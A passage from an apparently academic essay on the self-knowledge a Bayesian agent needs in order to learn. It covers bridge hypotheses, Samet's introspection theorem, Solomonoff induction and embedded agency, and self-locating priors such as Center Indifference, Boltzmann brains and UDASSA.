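2. To have those probabilities, she needs an account of what her inputs are and how the world produces them.
3. She cannot learn all of that account from her inputs, because she needs some of it before she can treat any input as evidence.

No single source states the whole argument. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, defend the claim about the probabilities of inputs. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, argues that a reasoner needs hypotheses linking its inputs to the world, and a sensible prior over those hypotheses. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove how much people can fail to learn when they are unsure what their evidence means. Their subject is disagreement rather than self-knowledge.

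### Being told that something is true

Grünwald and Halpern start from an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, and A doesn't know which two, so he gives himself a 1/3 chance of survival. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names B. If A only rules out the case in which B survives, two equally probable cases remain, and his chance of survival rises to 1/2. But it would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had named C, so A could apparently improve his prospects just by asking.

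A's mistake is to conditionalize on the fact that B will die, when his evidence is that the jailer said so. If C is the survivor, the jailer has to name B. If A is the survivor, the jailer can name either man, and A needs a probability $q$ that he would name B. Bayes's rule then gives

$$P(\text{A survives} \mid \text{jailer names B}) = \frac{\tfrac13 q}{\tfrac13 q + \tfrac13} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

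If the jailer picks at random, $q = 1/2$ and A's chance stays at 1/3. If the jailer never names C when he can avoid it, $q = 1$ and A's chance rises to 1/2. If he never names B when he can avoid it, $q = 0$ and A is certain to die.

The shortcut of crossing off cases works only if the agent is equally likely to receive the report in every case where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather rarely. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to the set of possibilities rather than to conditionalization, since A's three cases omit the jailer's choice. It also points out that the condition always holds when exactly one of the possible reports is true in each case. Coin tosses normally meet this requirement, so the coin agents could ignore how they came to see each toss. If a friend had shown them only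 the heads, however, eight heads would have been little or no evidence about the bias.

People often update without any such model of their inputs. Grünwald and Halpern discuss another puzzle, in which Judy Benjamin is lost and radios her headquarters. The reply gives her the odds that she is in one area rather than another if she is in Red territory. Before calling, she is unlikely to have listed everything headquarters might say and when they would say it, and she could not have known what kind of list she needed until she heard the reply. An agent therefore needs probabilities for her inputs to update correctly, but she can change her mind without them, and she can work them out after the input arrives. Even then, she has to be able to say what she received and what else she might have received.

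### A sensor that reads 1

The prisoner already knew that he was hearing a jailer speak, and he understood the words. Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, considers a reasoner that still has to connect its inputs with the world. Its hypotheses are about things like atoms or lamps, while its inputs are things like colours or digits. A bridge hypothesis links the two. Bensinger argues that a reasoner without any such link would collect data only to throw it away, because nothing in the data would count for or against its beliefs.

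Suppose a robot has one sensor, which reads 1. The robot knows that the light in the room never changes, and it considers two bridge hypotheses: either 1 means light and 0 means dark, or the reverse. Let $b$ be its credence that 1 means light, and let $\ell$ be its prior credence that the room is light. It treats the two questions as independent. The reading leaves two possibilities, that the room is light and 1 means light, or that the room is dark and 1 means dark. Therefore

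$$P(\text{light} \mid 1) = \frac{b\,\ell}{b\,\ell + (1-b)(1-\ell)}.$$

| Credence that 1 means light | Prior credence in light | Credence in light after any number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Further readings make no difference, because both remaining possibilities predict only 1s. In the first row, the robot is exactly as uncertain about the light after a million readings as it was at the start. The same is true if the lamp can go on and off, provided that the prior treats light and dark alike and the two bridges alike. Swapping light with dark and also swapping the two bridges then leaves the robot's predictions unchanged, so no sequence of readings can favour light over dark.

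In the third row, the robot has no initial opinion about its sensor but has one about the room. After one reading, its credence that 1 means light is also 0.9. It has learned what its sensor does by relying on what it already believed about the world. The argument is therefore too strong if it requires every agent to start with an opinion about which bridge is correct. The robot needs an asymmetry somewhere in its prior, either about itself or about the world, and in every row it also needs the list of bridges.

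### How much of the bridge an agent can learn

The robot can be uncertain about bridges and still learn about them. It could consider a third bridge, on which the sensor reads 1 whatever the light, and give each of the three a credence of 1/3. If the robot starts at 1/2 for light, the first 1 raises its credence in the broken sensor from 1/3 to 1/2, and a single 0 would rule out that bridge. The robot can therefore discover from its inputs that its sensor works. But if the sensor breaks in a way that none of the robot's bridges allows for, the robot has no hypothesis to shift its credence to.

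Adding every possible bridge doesn't solve this. Suppose the readings are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The lamp may be flashing while the bridge stays fixed, or the lamp may be steady while the sensor reverses its code after every reading. Both explanations predict the same future readings, so the robot can favour the flashing lamp only if its prior gives that explanation more probability. The prior could give simpler explanations more probability, but then the robot has to weigh a complication in the lamp against one in the sensor. Bensinger worries that a designer who separates physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses may penalise complexity too heavily in one kind relative to the other.

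Acemoglu and colleagues study the problem in a more general setting, with signals that are only statistically related to the truth. In the robot's case, suppose each reading is 1 with some unknown probability $p$, which may depend on whether the room is light. The robot's beliefs about its sensor consist of two probability densities for $p$, namely $f_L$ if the room is light and $f_D$ if it is dark. After endlessly many readings it knows the long-run frequency of 1s, $\rho$, but this settles the odds only up to

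$$\frac{P(\text{light} \mid \rho)}{P(\text{dark} \mid \rho)} = \frac{\ell}{1-\ell} \times \frac{f_L(\rho)}{f_D(\rho)}.$$

For example, suppose $f_L(p) = 2p$ and $f_D(p) = 2(1-p)$, so that frequent 1s are evidence of light but not proof. If the robot's credence in light starts at 1/2 and 70% of the readings are 1s, that credence approaches 0.7 and stays there. For another robot, with $f_L(p) = 3p^2$ and $f_D(p) = 3(1-p)^2$, it approaches about 0.84 on the same readings. Both robots expect 70% of future readings to be 1s, and nothing they learn will bring their credences in light closer together.

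This limits what an agent can expect from the convergence theorems for Bayesian mixtures, which concern predictions of the data. Two agents can agree in their predictions of every future input and still disagree about what is causing the inputs, because the data have not removed the differences between their priors about the sensor.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the disagreement can persist even as the agents become surer of what their signals mean. For any two agents who are certain how the signals work, there is a way to add vanishingly little doubt to their beliefs so that each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the two of them will go on disagreeing substantially. Whether this happens depends on the form of the doubt. In a standard example, it happens when the probability of large errors about the signals falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution,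 but not when it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution.

Their everyday example is an inspection for nuclear weapons. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country would look like strong evidence of a secret programme. If inspectors found it in every building, they would presumably suspect their instruments or the local geology. They can do this because they have an idea of how common weapons facilities are and of how instruments go wrong. Inspectors with neither idea could record how often the detector clicked, but they could not tell from that alone which explanation to prefer.

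An agent may therefore be able to learn any particular part of the bridge from her inputs, given enough other assumptions, but she can't learn all of it at once. This is because without a prior over bridges, or over bridges and worlds together, she can't use her inputs to choose between explanations that predict them equally well.

### Certainty about one's own credences

The economist Dov Samet proved that agents who conditionalize must know something about themselves. In his model, an agent's credences are themselves facts about the world. For each possible state $\omega$, let $t_\omega$ be the credences the agent has, after receiving her information, if $\omega$ is the actual state. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the states. *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards* (Samet 1996) defines three properties.

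- $\mu$ is a Bayesian prior for the agent if it agrees with her credences once she conditions it on them. Given that she has a credence of at least $p$ in $E$, for instance, $\mu$ must give $E$ a probability of at least $p$. The same must hold given any finite number of such facts about her credences.
- $\mu$ is an invariant prior if it equals the average of her later credences, weighted by $\mu$ itself: $\mu(E) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,t_\omega(E)$.
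- The agent is introspective in a state if she is certain, in that state, that she has the credences she actually has.

Samet's theorem is that $\mu$ is a Bayesian prior if and only if it is invariant and the agent is introspective with $\mu$-probability 1.

An example with two states shows why invariance is not enough. When the room is light, the agent has credence 2/3 that it is dark, and when it is dark, she has credence 2/3 that it is light. An even prior is invariant, because her average credence in light is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac12$. But it isn't Bayesian. She has credence 2/3 in darkness only when the room is light, so the prior's probability of darkness, conditional on her having that credence, is 0 instead of 2/3. She could work out the state of the room if she knew her own credence, but in each state she gives positive probability to having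 the credences she has in the other state.

We can prove by contradiction that a Bayesian prior requires introspection. Suppose there is a positive probability that the agent has a credence of at least $p$ in $E$ and also some positive credence $r$ that she doesn't. A Bayesian prior must agree with her credences once it is conditioned on them. Conditional on this situation, it must therefore give a probability of at least $r$ to her credence in $E$ being below $p$. But her credence in $E$ is at least $p$ in this situation, so that probability is zero. The situation therefore cannot have a positive probability.

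Samet's theorem is striking because it derives introspection without assuming it, but the self-knowledge it derives is narrow. It covers the agent's credences after an update, not her senses, her body or her place in the world. The robot with no idea what its sensor means can still satisfy the theorem, since it can be certain that its credence in light is 1/2. The theorem also doesn't establish that real people know their own credences. If someone is sometimes unsure how confident she is, the theorem implies only that no prior giving positive probability to those states is Bayesian for her in Samet's sense.

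### Rules that are not beliefs

Someone might accept everything so far about bridges and still deny that an agent's starting point contains information about itself. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* suggests why. Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises from geometry and the conclusion that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion, so Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles adds a premise about all three, and so on. Achilles never finishes because the Tortoise lacks a disposition to infer, and he only gives it more claims to accept.

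The same regress can arise if an agent needs a belief about how to use each of its inputs. If the robot must believe that 1 means light before it can respond to a 1, it may also need a belief about how that belief bears on its hypotheses, and so on. At some point it has to respond to the reading without consulting a belief. For example, a circuit might reduce the weight of certain hypotheses whenever the sensor reads 1. A thermostat turns on the heating in much the same way, and most people would not say it knows anything about its thermometer.

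This is a good objection to saying that every agent *knows* something about itself before it learns, but a weaker objection to the claim that an agent's design settles something about the agent. If an engineer reverses the wires of the robot's sensor and leaves the circuit alone, the robot will become confident that lit rooms are dark, because the circuit produces accurate credences only if the sensor works in a particular way. The robot need not represent this fact anywhere, but its success depends on the fact just as it would if the robot assumed it. The term "built-in self-information" covers both a credence about the sensor and a circuit that works only with a certain kind of sensor.

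### Predicting raw bits

Solomonoff's predictor looks like a counterexample to the argument. Each of its hypotheses is a distribution over sequences of bits, so it already gives a probability for the next input. The predictor needs no bridge, and it has no credences about sensors or itself.

The predictor's design still builds in several assumptions before the first bit arrives, apart from any background knowledge encoded in its reference machine. The inputs are bits that come one at a time in a single order, and the predictor keeps a perfect record of them. It conditionalizes on that record as certain, so no string of bits could lead it to conclude that it had misremembered an earlier one. Its hypotheses are only about that sequence, so its input channel and the boundary between itself and the source of the bits are the same under every hypothesis.

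The predictor also does without bridges only because it assigns probabilities only to bits. One program might simulate a lit room and print 1 for light, while another simulates a dark room and prints 1 for dark. Both print the same thing, and they have similar weights if their lengths are similar. The predictor can be almost certain that the next bit is 1, but finding its credence in light requires looking inside the programs and deciding what each part represents. The bridges are then part of the programs, and the rule that favours short programs also serves as a prior over bridges.

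Other ways of avoiding a separate class of bridge hypotheses also seem to move the assumptions elsewhere. Squark, a commenter on Bensinger's essay, described a formal theory in which the agent maps every hypothesis onto an "innate model" that already contains the bridging rules. Bensinger mentions updateless decision theory as a possible exception, because it does away with hypotheses that an agent updates, but he did not claim to understand it well enough to say whether it solves the problem. If it does, that still would not show that an agent can learn by updating without bridge hypotheses.

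### A reasoner outside its own world

Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, treats Solomonoff's method as the standard example of "Cartesian" induction, in which a reasoner assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. The alternative would be a method in which the reasoner treats itself, its inputs and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is learning about. Bensinger calls the search for such a method "naturalized induction" and regards it as an open problem.

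Bensinger explains the difficulty with two computers, Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent, Everett is the environment, and whatever one writes on its output tape appears on the other's input tape. Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies Alice's last bit, or writes its opposite. Each starts with a probability of 25%. If Alice writes 1 and receives 1, "always writes 1" and "copies Alice's last bit" rise to 50% each, and the other two fall to 0%. With more hypotheses, up to every computable one, Alice could predict a wider range of environments.

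However long the list, each hypothesis is about which bits Everett will write. But a real environment can also alter a computer's working memory or crush the computer. Bensinger argues that Alice cannot represent the possibility that a pill would erase its memories, because it can only ever consider one bridge, on which a 1 from Everett is a 1 on its input tape. Adding alternative bridges would help only if some of them allowed Alice and Everett to interact in ways other than exchanging bits.

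Part of this case seems too strong. A universal prior gives weight to programs that simulate entire physical worlds, including worlds that contain a computer like Alice. It can also allow for Alice's inputs to stop, if the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior represents the chance that the data end, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) interprets it. The objection is more convincing for damage that doesn't affect the inputs. If someone tampers with the weights in Alice's memory, Everett's bits may continue exactly as before while Alice's conclusions become worthless. Alice could have a detailed, correct model of the damaged computer and still carry on as if its own updating were sound, because no hypothesis about Everett's bits specifies which computer is doing the updating.

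In the discussion of Bensinger's essay, a commenter called V_V pointed out that even an agent like Alice can foresee its own destruction, as a state of the world in which it permanently loses its ability to gain reward. Bensinger agreed, but answered that the problem extends to every useful fact about the physical conditions of an agent's computations, and doubted that one fix would cover them all. V_V then questioned whether the Cartesian starting point matters much, arguing that a capable agent looks for whatever model explains its observations and helps it reach its goals. If that model needs a part that represents the agent, the agent can learn one, provided that it does not destroy itself first. V_V gave the example of people, who begin with an intuitive dualism of mind and body but have still learned from drugs and injuries that their thoughts depend on their brains.

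The human example is good evidence that an agent can start with a mistaken picture of itself and improve it. It is weaker evidence about Solomonoff's method, since people may not be restricted to hypotheses about a fixed stream of inputs, as Alice is. People also start with built-in help, such as pain, which protects their bodies long before they understand how those bodies work.

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a universal prior to predict the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses are semicomputable, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them, so none can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares agents of this kind to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every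 possible version of it in mind. A real agent is smaller than its world and can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. The theorems that guarantee convergence when an agent's hypotheses include the truth therefore don't apply to a real agent.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Ordinary AIXI predicts its inputs but not its actions, which it treats as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that people usually assumed, without proof, that the most direct way of making AIXI part of its world would fail. They examined "joint AIXI", which treats actions and inputs as a single sequence and applies a universal prior to the whole sequence.

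They tested it on a very simple environment, in which every input is a copy of the agent's last action. Ordinary AIXI does well here. It takes each action as given, so a short program that copies the action predicts every input correctly. Joint AIXI also has to explain the actions, and its hypotheses gain or lose weight according to how well they predict them. Wyeth and Hutter show that an adversary who picks the actions can prevent it from ever reliably predicting the copies. If someone rescales the universal prior so that its probabilities add up to 1, the problem disappears in this environment and in every other deterministic one. (Whether rescaling also works for environments with chance in them is an open question.)

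The negative result is a worst case, since joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose the troublesome ones. But it does show that ordinary AIXI benefits from its Cartesian boundary, which lets it assume that its actions need no explanation. That assumption is built-in self-information, and it is false of any physical agent. Without either the assumption or the rescaling, AIXI loses a guarantee.

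Meulemans and colleagues develop a fuller theory of agents that predict themselves. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" consider hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, including how the agent itself will act and learn. The agent can therefore be uncertain about its own policy and learn about it from its own actions.

An agent that includes its own actions in its hypotheses can also treat them as evidence about other things. Suppose it gives 80% credence to universes in which another agent runs the same program, and 20% to universes in which the other agent's choice is independent of its own. In both cases, it initially thinks each agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it then cooperates, its credence that the other agent will cooperate rises from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If it left its own actions out of its hypotheses, its credence would stay at 0.5.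 Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always creates some connection between the agents' actions, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents.

For such an agent to learn reliably, its hypotheses must include the true universe, which contains the agent and therefore its hypotheses too. One solution gives the hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", a device that can consistently answer questions about machines that consult it. Wyeth and Hutter explain that this allows a version of AIXI to belong to its own class of hypotheses. As an alternative, Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. These constructions largely answer the objection that universal reasoners can't have hypotheses about themselves,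 at least for agents with unlimited computing power.

An agent that chooses by comparing the expected results of its actions, conditional on taking each one, has to remain somewhat uncertain about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero, and the expected result of taking it, calculated by conditioning, is 0/0, which is undefined.

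Even embedded Bayesian agents do not learn everything about themselves. Meulemans and colleagues use a standard framework in which someone specifies a finite set of actions and a finite set of possible observations and rewards before the agent has any experience, and actions alternate with inputs. The agent can learn how it tends to act, but not which events in the universe count as its actions. Demski and Garrabrant hold that agents who are really part of the world have no well-defined input and output channels. If they are right, the boundary assumed in these theories is partly a choice made by whoever describes the agent, and "the agent's own inputs" in the original argument has no meaning until someone makes that choice.

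Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest towards removing the boundary between the agent and the world. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. To Wyeth and Hutter, this model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

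## Whether a prior can be neutral about who and where the agent is

An agent who learns every fact about the history of the universe may still not know which person in it she is, even if someone has already settled which events count as the agent's actions and inputs. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes imagines two indistinguishable rooms, R1 and R2, each containing one person. The two people are exact duplicates and know all about the arrangement. Each could describe their world completely and still be unable to work out from the description which room they are in.

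### Centered worlds

Philosophers represent this kind of ignorance with centered worlds, a device David Lewis presented in 1979. A possible world is a complete way the universe might be. A centered world adds a person and a time, called the center, so it also specifies who one is and what time it is. The two-room example has only one world but two centers at any given moment. A credence about which center one occupies is a self-locating credence.

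Most everyday uncertainty about location is what *Against Self-Location* calls superficially self-locating. In the paper's example, someone wakes without an alarm and doesn't know what time it is. In every world she considers possible, she woke at exactly one time, so learning the time also tells her something about which world she is in. Facts about how long people sleep can therefore guide her credences. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidates belong to the same world, as they do in the two rooms.

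An ur-prior that covers self-location assigns a probability to every center, and a world's probability is the sum of its centers' probabilities. An agent who wants to be neutral must therefore decide how to divide probability among worlds and how to divide each world's share among the people in it.

### Center Indifference

The obvious proposal is to divide it evenly. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, call this Center Indifference and state it as a constraint on the ur-prior: if $c_1$ and $c_2$ are centers belonging to the same world, then

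$$\Pr(c_1) = \Pr(c_2).$$

This is the strong form, and a weaker form requires equal probability only for people in the same world who have the same evidence. Builes defends a principle close to the weak one, on which an agent whose evidence leaves open two centers in the same world should think them equally probable.

Builes argues that the principle avoids the usual trouble with indifference because it specifies how to divide up the possibilities. There also seems to be no reason to favour one center over another, since "I am in R1" and "I am in R2" describe the same world, so neither can be the simpler or more explanatory theory of it. Uneven credences lead to an odd disagreement. Suppose the person in R2 will soon be tortured, and each of the two people is 90% confident of being in R1. They have the same evidence, yet each thinks the other is probably the one in danger.

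Infinite worlds are harder, because equal credences over infinitely many duplicates would all have to be zero. Builes would rather give up the rule that probabilities add up over infinite lists than the requirement of equal credences, but also offers a version of that requirement that applies only to finite cases.

Even in finite cases, Center Indifference does not determine how to compare worlds with different populations. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake Beauty on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Dogramaci and colleagues discuss two rules that both treat the centers within a world equally. Self-sampling divides all of a world's probability among its centers. Self-indication gives each center in a world a fraction $1/N$ of the world's probability,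 where $N$ is the largest number of centers in any world. Any remaining probability goes to a "null center", the possibility that the world is actual and the agent never exists in it.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, null center | 0 | 1/4 |
| Heads, given that she is awake | 1/2 | 1/3 |
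| Heads, given that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If Beauty woke and was told it was Monday, self-sampling would make her two-thirds confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Self-indication avoids this by treating her existence as evidence for worlds with more people in them. Both priors give heads and tails 1/2 before she takes her existence into account, so this even split does not determine which prior is neutral.

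### Ten people in ten worlds

Strong Center Indifference also has sceptical consequences, which Dogramaci and colleagues illustrate with a small model. There are ten possible worlds, each with ten people, whose experiences are $e_1$ to $e_{10}$. In every world nine people are deluded and one is not, and the exception is a different person in each world. An agent who is indifferent among the worlds, and among the people in each, gives each of the 100 centers a probability of 1/100.

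Suppose she then finds that she is having experience $e_3$. This leaves ten centers, one in each world, and only one of them is free of delusion. Therefore

$$P(\text{deluded} \mid e_3) = \frac{9 \times \tfrac{1}{100}}{10 \times \tfrac{1}{100}} = 0.9.$$

She would get the same answer from any other experience. No world contains two people with the same experience, so the weak principle doesn't apply here. The result depends on giving equal probability to people whose experiences differ.

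The model stipulates that most people are deluded in every world, and an agent could reply that her prior gives such worlds very little weight. But scientific evidence might favour one of them. Some cosmological theories imply a universe so vast that matter occasionally comes together by chance into a conscious brain, complete with false memories. Such brains are called Boltzmann brains, and in a large enough universe most of the centers with any given person's evidence might belong to them. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, works out what follows. If $E$ is the agent's evidence, then

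$$P(\text{large and ordinary} \mid E) = P(\text{large} \mid E) \times P(\text{ordinary} \mid E, \text{large}).$$

"Large" means the universe contains many Boltzmann brains, and "ordinary" means the agent is an ordinary human. Indifference makes the last factor almost zero, so she cannot be confident both that the cosmologists are right and that she is an ordinary human who has learned from them.

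The agent need not conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains is "cognitively unstable", because anyone who believes it has reason to distrust the evidence for it. Elga replies with the example of someone who swallows what she takes to be aspirin, then reads on the bottle that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on labels. Conditionalization gives a definite answer once her prior is complete, even though she seems unable either to trust the label or to dismiss it. If her prior gave no chance to seeing that label without having taken the drug, she should be certain that she took it. If the drug makes people see strings of 100 random characters, a legible label is strong evidence that she did not take it, though something else may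 well be wrong.

A brain assembled at random could also have almost any experience, so coherent memories of learning physics may be poor evidence that an agent is such a brain. Dogramaci and colleagues add that an agent who thinks she is massively hallucinating has little reason to trust any particular cosmology, since she might be a lone lunatic. Elga's analysis removes the instability, but it does not let the agent accept the science and keep an ordinary view of herself.

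### Favouring undeceived observers

Many replies to scepticism justify trust in oneself, for example by arguing that an agent who did not trust her own experience could not inquire into anything. This argument gives her no reason to think that other people are undeceived, but under Center Indifference she can trust herself only if she thinks that most people are undeceived. Dogramaci and colleagues point out a strange result. If engineers started learning to keep brains in vats and feed them false experiences, an agent who combined Center Indifference with self-trust would have to become confident that the project would fail or that humanity would end first.

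The alternative they explore is Center Bias, which gives an undeceived center more probability than a deceived one in the same world. A discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bias. If $d = 0.1$, each deceived center gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. In the model with ten worlds, the agent's credence that she is deluded becomes

$$\frac{9d}{1+9d},$$

which is 0.47 for $d = 0.1$ and 0.08 for $d = 0.01$. If a universe contained a million deceived duplicates for every ordinary person, $d$ would have to be below one in a million before she could think it more likely than not that she was ordinary. She has to choose this number before seeing any evidence. Carroll rejects the strategy altogether, on the grounds that choosing a probability distribution over observers cannot make the duplicates harmless.

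Center Bias also interferes with credences about chance. Suppose an undeceived person sees a green room on Monday and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a new person appears on Tuesday in a white room under green light and is deceived about its colour. If it lands tails, the new person appears in a green room. With $d = 0.1$, the biased versions of the two rules give the following priors.

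| | Self-sampling with bias | Self-indication with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 20/44 | 10/40 |
| Heads, Tuesday (deceived) | 2/44 | 1/40 |
| Tails, Monday | 11/44 | 10/40 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 11/44 | 10/40 |
| Heads, null center | 0 | 9/40 |
| Heads, given that it is Monday | 20/31, about 0.65 | 1/2 |

Under biased self-sampling, someone who knows that it is Monday is 65% confident that a fair coin will land heads that night. The heads and tails worlds have the same number of people, so without the bias she would be 50% confident. Self-indication gives the right answer here by making the agent less likely to exist in worlds with more deception.

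But self-indication with bias conflicts with Reflection, the principle that an agent's present credence should equal the average she expects of her future rational credences. Suppose an agent with her eyes closed knows that the wall in front of her will look red when she opens them, and gives a 1% probability to trick lighting that makes a wall of another colour look red. She is deceived only if she sees the wall under trick lighting. With $d = 0.1$, her credence in the trick drops to about 0.1% when she opens her eyes, although she knew exactly what she would see. If she can choose whether to open them, she can make herself more confident that the lighting is normal just by looking. Self-indication without bias also violates Reflection in Sleeping Beauty, but that case, unlike this one, relies on tampering with memory.

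One repair is to discount a person's whole life if she is deceived at any point in it. The agent then has the same credence in the trick before and after she looks, but her credences can again differ from the known chances. Suppose Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and have the same evidence. A fair coin will decide whether both die or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate a red room and Sally will see a real one, so Harry's life is discounted only in the world where they survive. With $d = 0.1$, each of them gives death a probability of $2/(2 + 1.1)$, about 65%, instead of 50%.

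A defender who denies that a person fooled by a lamp is deceived in the relevant sense needs a definition of that sense, and nobody has a good one. Defining deception as a mismatch between experience and the world is too broad, since it includes someone who knowingly shines a red light on a white wall. Counting people as deceived when the credences that are rational on their evidence are inaccurate is circular, because the prior was supposed to determine which credences are rational. Dogramaci and Schoenfield, who also co-wrote the later paper, had argued in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain* (2025) that even evidence for "zillions" of duplicate Boltzmann brains does not confirm that one is among them. The later paper concedes that their formal arguments against Center Indifference gave no new reason to reject it. The case for bias therefore rests mainly on the sceptical results, and it has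 considerable drawbacks.

### Positions with nobody in them

All these rules spread probability over positions that somebody occupies, and some add a null center. In *The tyranny of the objective*, Schwarz objects to starting with impersonal facts and then adding special rules for self-location. Ordinary evidence is about what is happening here and now, so Schwarz would build priors out of centered possibilities from the beginning.

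Schwarz criticises an argument by Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell that an agent's evidence supports the existence of many universes. Suppose there are either one or two universes, and each has a 10% chance of containing a single observer and is otherwise uninhabited. The agent finds that her universe is inhabited. Whether this favours two universes depends on which positions her prior covers.

| Positions the prior covers | Probability of her evidence if there is one universe | If there are two | Factor in favour of two |
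|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabited ones, plus a dummy in worlds with no observers | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Inhabited ones, plus null centers (self-indication) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 |
| All positions equally, inhabited or not | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

In the first row, the evidence is more probable with two universes because there are two chances for somebody to exist. In the last row, the agent treats her position as given and asks how likely it was to be inhabited, so the other universe makes no difference.

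Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell use a prior of the first kind, which Schwarz calls consistent but entirely implausible. It is odd to give empty positions some probability in a world with no observers but none in a world with an observer. But including all the empty positions requires a way to count them. Universes are convenient units in this example, but within a single universe an agent could count planets or equal volumes of space, which would give different priors.

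### Weighting observers by their addresses

Another proposal, now known as UDASSA, uses a universal prior to weight observers. Finney (2005) set it out in *UD + ASSA*, drawing on ideas of Wei Dai and others. The name combines "universal distribution", which is essentially Solomonoff's prior, and "absolute self-selection assumption", which is the assumption that an agent should regard her present moment of experience as drawn at random from all such moments.

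According to the later *Summary of UDASSA*, most of the weight of observers like us probably comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer. The second part works like an address. If two duplicates in the same universe have addresses of 30 and 33 bits, the first gets about eight times as much probability. UDASSA therefore violates even the weak form of Center Indifference. Paul Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* applies the complexity prior directly to experiences, without first choosing a universe.

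An advantage of unequal weights is that infinitely many observers can each have a positive probability while the total stays finite, because their addresses must get longer and longer. UDASSA may also reduce the threat from Boltzmann brains, since most places in an immense universe have very long addresses. But the address "the first random duplicate of the person at this address" is only a fixed number of bits longer than the person's own. If that number is 20, the duplicate gets about a millionth of the person's weight. With a different machine, the number might be 2, and the duplicate would get a quarter.

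Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* calls the theory universal because any other sampling assumption can outperform it only by a factor that depends on how complicated that assumption is. Universal priors generally have this guarantee, which leaves the choice of machine open. That choice matters more here than it did for coin tosses, because data can correct a bad prior over coins, but two duplicates receive the same data. If the machine gives one duplicate eight times the weight of the other, nothing they observe while they remain duplicates will change that ratio.

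Dai later rejected the self-selection half of the theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), he imagines being a simulated mind with no hope of escape, whose captor throws a ten-sided die and makes 90 extra copies of him if it lands on 0. The captor then asks whether the die landed on 0. All the copies must give the same answer, and the captor will support Dai's family if it is right. If Dai counts the 91 copies that exist when the die lands on 0 and the single copy in each of the other nine outcomes, he should be 91% confident that it landed on 0. But he would still answer "no", because that answer helps his family in nine outcomes out of ten. He concluded that he could choose well by considering outcomes directly, without self-locating probabilities.

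Finney replied to Dai that the choice would be the same if the copies had lived separate lives for days, and in that case most people would agree that they were probably in the larger group. This seems right. The example shows that a self-locating credence can be the wrong number to bet with, but the credence may still be reasonable.

### Whether there is a right answer

*Against Self-Location* goes further than Dai and argues that rationality places no constraint on purely self-locating credences, except perhaps that they be coherent. A physical process produces the result of a die roll, and an even split is a reasonable first guess about that process, but no process puts a person in R1 rather than R2. Builes infers from the lack of any reason to favour one room that the credences should be equal, whereas the paper infers that they can be anything, since no reason could ever bear on the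 matter. It adds that giving each conscious observer an equal share of credence is itself a choice of partition, and that one could instead give equal shares to equal amounts of mass.

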